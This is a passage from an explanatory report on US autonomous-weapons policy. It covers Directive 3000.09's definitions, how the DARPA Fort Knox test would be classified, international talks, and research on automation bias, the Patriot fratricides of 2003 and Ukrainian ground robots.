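The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy*. The 2023 version dropped "human" without changing the definition's meaning, because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

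A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the single target or "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. A weapon ordered to attack the three tanks in a clearing is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to attack any T-90 in the valley is autonomous if it finds and attacks them without further approval from the operator.

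The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer the munition to its target. The operator only has to keep control of which targets to attack.

Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence. A gun that uses radar and simple rules to shoot down incoming missiles is an autonomous weapon system if it selects which missile to shoot at, but a vehicle that uses neural networks is not one if a person selects each target.

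### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive does not define "appropriate" or use the phrase "human in the loop". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the kind of warfare, and that judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, and against what.

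Missile defence shows why the Pentagon wanted this flexibility. A ship's crew may have only a few seconds to stop several missiles, and the ship could be sunk if a person had to approve each shot. The crew can instead use their judgment earlier, by switching the system to automatic only when they expect an attack and no friendly aircraft are near.

Exercising judgment in advance is harder on the ground. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, former Army Ranger Ray Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. He opposes them in close ground combat, where a figure in a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot.

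Ramos bases his case partly on his own mistake. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but he would not have let it make the decision.

His story also supports the other side, since a person with good information and experienced soldiers still chose wrongly. It does not show whether a machine would have done better, but a machine could not have told the commander at once that the decision was its responsibility, as Ramos did. Under the directive, people keep this responsibility even when a weapon is autonomous, and anyone who authorises, directs or operates one must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

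### Testing

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through verification, validation and testing. Verification checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks that it suits its purpose. The tests must show that the system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The directive lists jamming, decoys, coding errors and operator mistakes among the possible causes of failure.

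The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or request operator input again. The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs.

Two of the requirements are in tension. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data, and DARPA says RACER's teams can do this in a day. But after the first round of operational testing, any software change requires appropriate retesting to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. A team could retrain a target detector for a new kind of camouflage in a day and still need days on a range before anyone should rely on it with a weapon. Automated tests and simulation, which the directive encourages, would shorten the wait.

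The directive gives no maximum failure rate. It requires "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. A single number would make little sense for both a jammer and a missile, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon would want 30 or 3,000 successful runs from a system like the one at Fort Knox.

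### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon system normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, when troops can begin using it in operations, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that the system has passed a legal review.

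The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous ones;
- weapons that protect staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft from sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision and only against equipment;
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, also under supervision and only against equipment;
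- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer aimed at radios.

The last two exemptions matter for robot scouts. An army could fit a scout with a gun that automatically shoots down attacking drones, or with a jammer that picks its own frequencies, without senior review. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is also worded more loosely than the one for crewed vehicles, because it does not limit the weapon to intercepting sudden or massed attacks. A broad reading might let a robot scout fire at a tank that threatened it, if "equipment" includes a tank with a crew inside.

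The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. It is unclear how often, if ever, the Pentagon has used the review. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a congressional research report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). In 2022 Horowitz confirmed that the full process had still not been triggered, according to FedScoop. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The Pentagon had still disclosed very little by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

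The absence of reviews up to 2022 could mean that the armed forces were not developing weapons that needed one. Or they may have designed weapons to avoid the requirement by keeping an operator in charge of target selection, in which case the directive would still have influenced what they built.

Human Rights Watch accepts that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having a process, but considers the directive inadequate for the ethical, legal and security risks. It is a set of internal procedures, and Horowitz himself said that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

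### Classifying the Fort Knox system

The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover a RACER buggy that only drives and watches, however little help the buggy needs. The directive becomes relevant when someone adds a rocket launcher or an explosive drone. The table treats the simulated rocket at Fort Knox as a real weapon.

| Step | Who did it at Fort Knox | Effect on the classification |
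|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to search | Operator | None, because the operator chose a place and not yet a target |
| Driving and scanning | Software | None |
| Marking a possible target | Software | None, because a semi-autonomous weapon may point out targets to its operator |
| Sending two vehicles forward in support | Not reported | None, unless the software also chose what to attack |
| Selecting the target | Operator, by approving the attack | Makes the system semi-autonomous |
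| Aiming | Not reported | None |
| Firing | Operator | None, because software may time the shot at a target the operator has selected |

The system is semi-autonomous because an operator selects each target. It would become an autonomous weapon system if its designers let the software select the target. Automating only the launch would not change its classification. For example, the operator could approve an attack on a particular tank and let the vehicle fire when it had a clear shot.

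It would also fall outside that category if the operator had only a veto. Suppose the screen showed a marked tank and a ten-second countdown, and the vehicle fired unless the operator pressed "stop". The directive would count this as an autonomous weapon system, because the weapon could attack without further input. The countdown version differs by one button on the screen and perhaps a few lines of code, but it would need two rounds of senior approval unless an exemption applied.

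The drone could also change the classification. If the operator sends it at a tank already on the screen, it is like a homing missile, which the directive counts as semi-autonomous as long as the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected target. If the operator sends it over a ridge to attack whatever tank it finds there, the drone is autonomous, even though a person launched it.

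The 2012 directive also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from selecting new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 text drops this sentence, but a vehicle that switched to choosing its own targets when the radio link failed would have an autonomous mode, and so would lose its exemption from review. Under either version, designers who want to avoid the review have to make the vehicle hold its fire when the link fails.

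### DARPA's statement that the system complies

DARPA has said that it designed the system to comply with the directive. The press accounts, including the one by 商傳媒, support this with regard to the division of work between operator and software, because the operator had to approve any attack.

An agency can comply with most of the directive's rules by running an early experiment with an operator in charge. A semi-autonomous weapon does not need senior review, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. DARPA's work may also have been outside the directive. Its text covers the design and testing of weapons, but Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it does not cover science and technology research, the kind of work DARPA does.

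The hard requirements to meet would be those on testing, interfaces and training, which also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. DARPA has published no evidence that the system resists jamming and decoys, or that trained soldiers understand what it will do next. It did not claim to have finished that work, and "designed to comply" describes an intention. The Army or another service would have to produce the evidence before sending armed versions to war.

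### The dispute over the definitions

The order to update the directive started a debate about what the new version should contain. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the law and security website Just Security, Tan (2026) argues that people in the debate conflate different terms and that the Pentagon should tighten its existing definitions instead of replacing them.

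There is a good case for keeping the existing definitions. They depend on who selects the target, which can usually be established, rather than on how advanced the software is, since that changes every few months. A definition based on machine learning would have left out older automatic guns and would now cover nearly every new weapon. Programme managers, lawyers and foreign governments have also worked with the existing terms for 14 years, and replacing them would cast doubt on earlier approvals and agreements.

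*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, proposes a bigger change. It would treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, because this software combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike. The drone or missile that carries out the strike may have very little autonomy.

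The Fort Knox test illustrates the problem because the vehicle that fired the rocket may not have been the one that marked the target. An inspector who examined only the launcher would find a simple machine that fires on command. A developer could describe the detector on the other vehicle as a decision aid, which would put it outside a directive that covers only weapon systems.

The existing definition of a semi-autonomous weapon partly addresses this objection, because it already includes software that identifies targets and points them out to operators. The Pentagon could add a sentence saying that this applies wherever the software runs. Such an update, of the kind Tan favours, would bring the detector under the testing rules without changing what "autonomous" means.

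Deciding what counts as selection is harder. The directive defines it as identifying a target for engagement. If software marks an object as a tank and the operator presses "approve" two seconds later, the operator has formally selected the target, but the software did nearly all the identifying. Changing the wording cannot settle whether the operator exercised judgment in those two seconds, because that depends on how operators behave, which researchers have studied in experiments.

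*Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article published in the Washington Examiner in early September, argues for building human control into the software instead of relying on definitions. For example, a launcher could reject any command that lacks a code only the operator's device can produce. This would stop faulty software from firing by itself, but it wouldn't stop an operator from approving too readily.

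### Pressure to move faster

The June 2026 memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and critics worry that the update will also remove safeguards. In a 12 June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He also questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyse the risks.

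One of Gallego's arguments applies directly to US European Command, which operates on allies' territory. If an American weapon killed local civilians, the host country might restrict US forces' use of its bases or airspace. This would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident, for example by tricking hastily fielded software into misidentifying a target. Gallego asked the Pentagon to say by 26 June whether it had studied this possibility and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their countries.

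Congress may also write rules. A Senate committee approved draft legislation on autonomous weapons and military AI in the summer of 2026. The House version of the defence bill is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update the directive while considering many of the same issues. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* judged that the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path through the full Congress. A law would be harder to weaken than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite alone.

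### The October 2026 report on the Pentagon's AI guidelines

On 14 October, the day before the Fort Knox test, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a report on how the Pentagon follows its own guidelines for AI. It surveyed ten officials who were working on ten weapons and tools, including software that identifies targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main findings:

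- Most of the officials' teams had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines.
- Four officials said that the requirements for their projects were not aligned with them.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.
- Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations.

The last figure may not be bad news, since a team that has looked for risks should find some. The four projects with unaligned requirements are more worrying, because engineers build and test a system against its requirements. If the requirements do not mention monitoring, for instance, a contractor has little reason to provide it.

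The GAO's sample covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12% and 74%. NPR does not mention RACER or the Fort Knox vehicles.

The report also does not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. The guidelines are six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, said they were not binding instructions. However, the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, which builds on the same principles.

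The office that helps teams apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, a figure that *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. The GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other seven. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and define the office's responsibilities more clearly, but had done neither by 22 October.

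In January, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting deadlines for the planned command. Directive 3000.09 relies on officials to test and monitor weapons properly, but the GAO's findings are a reason to doubt that enough of them have the time and expertise.

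### Distinction and proportionality

International law already limits how any weapon may be used, autonomous or not. The duty of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The duty of proportionality forbids them to launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The United States has not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties in detail, but it accepts both as binding.

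False alarms make it hard for a weapon that chooses its own targets to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, as the law of war requires. Where targets are rare, a vehicle that fired at every alarm could attack mostly bushes, sheds and tractors, including some tractors with drivers. Using the same detector can be lawful if a person rejects the false alarms.

Proportionality is difficult for another reason. A detector would give an enemy armoured vehicle parked beside a farmhouse the same label and score whether the house was empty or a family was inside. To judge the attack, someone has to estimate who is in the house, what the blast would do to it, and how much destroying the vehicle matters to the battle that day. A commander can make part of this judgment in advance by sending an autonomous weapon only where there are no civilians, but that judgment holds only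 while civilians stay away.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have met since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons to discuss whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. On 21 November 2026, they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), from The Science Diplomat, reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that the governments had not decided whether it will be legally binding.

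The United States had proposed a slower path, with five years of work towards a nonbinding agreement. Such an agreement would fit Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can change or waive without other countries' consent. Russia has also resisted binding rules. In December 2024 it was one of three countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 supported. Opposition to a treaty has extended beyond those three countries. In 2023 the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* listed ten countries, including China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom, that were investing heavily in the technology and had consistently resisted a binding agreement.

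Austria, Mexico and many other states want a treaty. Most of them want it to ban autonomous weapons that people can't adequately control or use lawfully, and to limit all others. They argue that voluntary principles will not restrain an army that expects an advantage from breaking them. Opponents mainly argue that a treaty does little if the countries with the most advanced weapons stay out. Supporters can point to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which made such mines much less acceptable even though the United States and Russia never joined it.

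The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has recommended binding rules since 2021. The rules would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and any autonomous weapon that targets people. They would restrict what other autonomous weapons can target, where and for how long they can be used, and in what situations, for example by excluding places where civilians are present. In 2023 the committee's president and the UN secretary-general called on governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. Under the new timetable, even a draft may not be ready until late 2028.

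These proposals would hardly affect the Fort Knox system as DARPA tested it, because an operator selected the target. If the software selected targets, the Red Cross's rules would allow it to attack tanks under strict limits but never soldiers on foot. The US directive has no such ban, but it would require senior officials' approval for a weapon that selects people as targets.

### What the United States and China said in November 2026

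Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its published summary of the meeting.

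Bessent's wording could also mean very different things. It could require a person to be involved in every decision to attack a target, which would go further than Directive 3000.09 and rule out automatic missile defence. Or it could require only that a person decide when to switch a weapon on, a requirement American policy already meets. China's phrase is just as flexible. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons partly by the fact that nobody could stop them once they had started. By that standard, a weapon that chose its own targets could still count as under human control if it had an off switch.

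## How well human approval works

The operator at Fort Knox could reject an attack, but could judge only what the vehicles had found and sent. Such approval makes a weapon safer only if the operator rejects the machine's wrong suggestions. In the invented example, about 20 of the 29 alarms were false. An operator who rejected 90% of the false alarms would still approve about two attacks on harmless objects. One who accepted every alarm would approve all 20, the same result as if the vehicles had chosen their own targets.

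### Information, time and freedom to refuse

To catch a mistake, an operator needs enough information to recognise it, enough time to look, and the freedom to say no.

The information given to the operator should include something the software has not already used. A picture cropped around a box labelled "tank" lets the operator check the shape, but it does not show a family in the farmhouse next door or a friendly unit that has just moved into the area. A wider view, a second sensor or a map of friendly positions could reveal mistakes that the operator would miss in the cropped picture.

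The time a person has to review a target depends on the threat and on how many other decisions are waiting. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a fighter pilot who supervises drones might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly included in a rapid list of targets. Software can save time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran to bring commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. The time saved helps commanders check targets more carefully only if they do not use all of it to approve more targets.

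An operator is not really free to refuse if superiors order them to trust the machine or punish them for hesitating, or if the screen offers no workable alternative. *Don't blame me (2026)* used a simulated drone task to examine what responsibility remains when a person can only approve or ignore an AI's recommendations. The AI always removed the most unsuitable options. The paper argues that if it had left one suitable and one unsuitable action, oversight would have been ineffective and blaming the human unreasonable. The participants were not experts and their choices had no real consequences, but a designer of a target-approval screen faces the same problem.

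### Experiments with advice from AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. It leads people to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Early experiments were mostly small and American. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. The aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

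Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

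Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people at a university and 423 online. They told participants that mistakes in the simulation would mean killing children. Each participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

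When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In those rounds, their accuracy fell from an initial 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes. When it agreed, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although its agreement was random and therefore uninformative.

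The task tested memory under heavy uncertainty, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it does not resemble how armies identify targets. The task is more relevant to an operator looking at a blurred shape at dusk than to one with a clear view of a tank. Participants were also less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", so they did not follow the robot blindly.

In the newest experiment, run in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were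 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI, and attitudes toward it.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups. They counted a round as aversion when participants received correct advice and did not change their answers. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which participants had already answered correctly.

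Cadets showed a lower rate of automation bias than the public, which is encouraging but does not prove that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students as well as training them, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The public had also taken the test three years before the cadets did. The cadets were not serving soldiers, and they were not under fire when they took the test.

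In all these experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An operator who receives a picture already labelled "tank" has no earlier answer to defend, and may accept the label more readily. Experienced professionals have this problem too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* cites research in which flight crews cross-checked less when they had an automated aid, and dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

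A more reliable machine can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more errors from automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a detector raises 20 false alarms and the operator catches 90% of them, so two get through. If a detector five times better raises only four, but the operator has become complacent and catches half, two still get through.

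### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. An operator must authorise each launch in its semi-automatic mode, but in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The Patriot's electronic request for identification received no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire,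 and they did, killing both airmen.

The crew had too little information to recognise the mistake. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and was broad enough to include a descending Tornado.

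More time would also have helped, because the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew were free to wait, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the ministry, the crew themselves decided to fire, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado.

The British inquiry also listed the rules of engagement, the aircraft's route and misleading instructions to aircrew as contributing factors. US Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the jet had followed the rules and fired in what they perceived as self-defence. Its investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*.

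After that shooting, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had crews keep the launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot since the 1970s, explains how this precaution failed in April. He writes that radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

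The Washington Post (2004) reported that Central Command found operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement gave little protection if they were all relying on the same kind of misleading radar data. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

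The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but its crews in the war faced nine enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. With that many friendly flights, even a very rare identification error could kill allied airmen. The board recommended giving operators more control and improving identification equipment and communications.

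Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traced the problem to the years before the war. The Army's tests had revealed identification errors, but this information had not reached the crews' training, which emphasised routine drills over judgment. Air defence systems had long had to operate under "positive human control", a phrase that nobody had clearly defined. Hawley later wrote that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

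### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Adding vehicles can take away the time that a careful check needs. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that term for the number of robots one person can operate at once. The usual estimate is

*N* = (time a robot can be left alone / time it needs attention) + 1.

The estimate builds on *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, in which Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by how long a person can neglect it. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues applied the idea to teams of robots.

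Suppose each vehicle can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs the operator's attention for 30 seconds. While the first vehicle works alone, the operator can attend to three others, so *N* = 90/30 + 1 = 4. These times are invented, and one of them is different in each row of the table.

| Situation | Seconds alone | Seconds of attention | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 30 | 4 |
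| Driving software needs help less often | 270 | 30 | 10 |
| Operator needs 15 seconds to recall what each vehicle was doing | 90 | 45 | 3 |
| Judging each target takes longer | 90 | 90 | 2 |
| False alarms interrupt more often | 30 | 30 | 2 |

An army could therefore lose much of the benefit of good driving software if its target detector raises too many alarms.

The estimate also assumes that vehicles send requests to the operator one at a time. In the original example, four vehicles each need 30 seconds of the operator's time in every two-minute cycle, which fills the operator's schedule. If all four report a target at once, the operator won't look at the last vehicle's picture for 90 seconds, which is longer than the Patriot crew had for its whole decision. Simultaneous reports are likely when vehicles search the same ground, because several may see the same enemy platoon or row of parked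 tractors at once.

Queues form even when alarms are unrelated. If both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, a vehicle waits about 31 seconds on average for the operator. The operator is still idle about a fifth of the time, so a test that measured only how busy the operator was could miss these delays.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that, in simulations of robots surveying an area, one person could always manage at least as many robots as the fan-out estimate predicts. The order in which the person attended to the robots also greatly affected how fast they covered the area. A scout that waits in view of a tank may be destroyed, not just lose time as a survey robot would. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a model that predicts team size more accurately than models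 based on neglect time.

### The case for machine detection

People can also make terrible mistakes by trusting a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

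Supporters of machine detection argue that software does not get tired or frightened. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 active-duty personnel trained to find threats on the seabed. They searched sonar images over more than 24 hours without sleep. They did one session unaided while they were alert and three, as they grew more tired, with software that highlighted possible targets but made some false alarms and misses. Their accuracy with the software held steady.

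This is better evidence about military users than the tests with students, but it does not prove that the software prevented mistakes. Tired participants never worked without it, so their accuracy might have held steady anyway. Fatigue also made them worse at judging when they were right, and they became more confident in their false alarms. That would matter to a commander who decided whether to attack based partly on how sure the operator sounded.

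Missile defence offers a stronger argument for automation. Nine ballistic missiles threatened defended areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successful Patriot engagements and one probable success against them. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. Hawley criticises the Patriot's use but accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to control each launch.

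He also doubts that people can reliably supervise a system that rarely needs them. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Unlike a Patriot crew under missile attack, a robot scout can usually withdraw while the operator takes another look. Losing an unoccupied vehicle is also more acceptable than losing a crew, which weakens the case for a hurried shot. These advantages disappear if the vehicle is protecting soldiers under fire.

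### Which remedies have been tested

After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootings to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's identifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. The Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved people out of the job before they became truly proficient. This is evidence against relying on a few extra lessons, but not against the longer training with difficult and unfamiliar cases that Hawley recommends.

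Telling people how far to trust an aid changes their behaviour. In the aircraft test, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. But the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, so the experiment could not show whether such statements reduce mistakes. Holbrook's robot gave only a general warning that it was fallible, and most people still deferred to it when it disagreed with them.

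A detector could instead show its uncertainty about each object. This would help only if the figure matched how often the detector was right, and ordinary detector scores often do not. A crew that saw "95%" beside a tractor might check it less carefully than if the screen showed no number.

A second view helps most when it adds new information. Three groups of operators agreed about the F/A-18 and were all wrong. A drone that looks at a supposed tank from another side is more useful than a second person looking at the same picture. The extra step must also work as its users expect, which the Patriot's standby setting did not.

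Some designs make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such designs reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage users to verify the advice independently, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice is not enough, because Holbrook's participants did this and still trusted the advice too much. However, they could not look at the marked images again, whereas a vehicle's operator could zoom in or move the camera.

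*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, limiting workload, and auditing a sample of approvals. The aircraft and robot experiments did not test these measures. An army could test them by planting false alarms among real ones and counting how many each operator approved. An operator who rejected 30 planted alarms in a row would probably approve fewer than 10% of similar ones, by the rule of three. This estimate holds only if the operator did not know about the test and worked at the pace of a real mission.

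## Ground robots in the war in Ukraine and in other army trials

The war in Ukraine is a much better source than any staged test on ground robots' losses, radio links, repair and cost, because the robots there are used heavily and work among mines and attack drones. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of more than 100,000 front-line missions between the start of 2026 and 20 August. At Fort Knox, nobody shot at the vehicles, and a mechanic could have driven out to any that broke down. The war is a weaker source on autonomy, because people drive most of the robots by remote control.

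### Supplies and wounded soldiers

Ground robots in the war in Ukraine are used mostly for transport. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion just for ground robots, about 95% of robot tasks are supply runs or evacuations and 2% are combat, according to Bidochko.

Large trucks take supplies as far as distribution points in the rear. Soldiers transfer the supplies to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and carry them the last stretch on foot. Each transfer makes the load smaller and creates another pattern of movement that Russian reconnaissance can notice. The TerMIT, a tracked robot from the Ukrainian company Tencore, can carry up to 400 kilograms, according to the League of Ukrainian Canadians' *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution*. Moving that much on foot would take 20 soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each.

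The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a colonel's estimate that robots carry 70% of the brigade's front-line supplies. The 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment reports that robots make up to 90% of its deliveries. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) gives roughly 80% for Ukrainian front-line supply in general. That is probably too high, because the 70% and 90% figures come from units that specialise in robots, and heavy aerial drones bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some forward positions.

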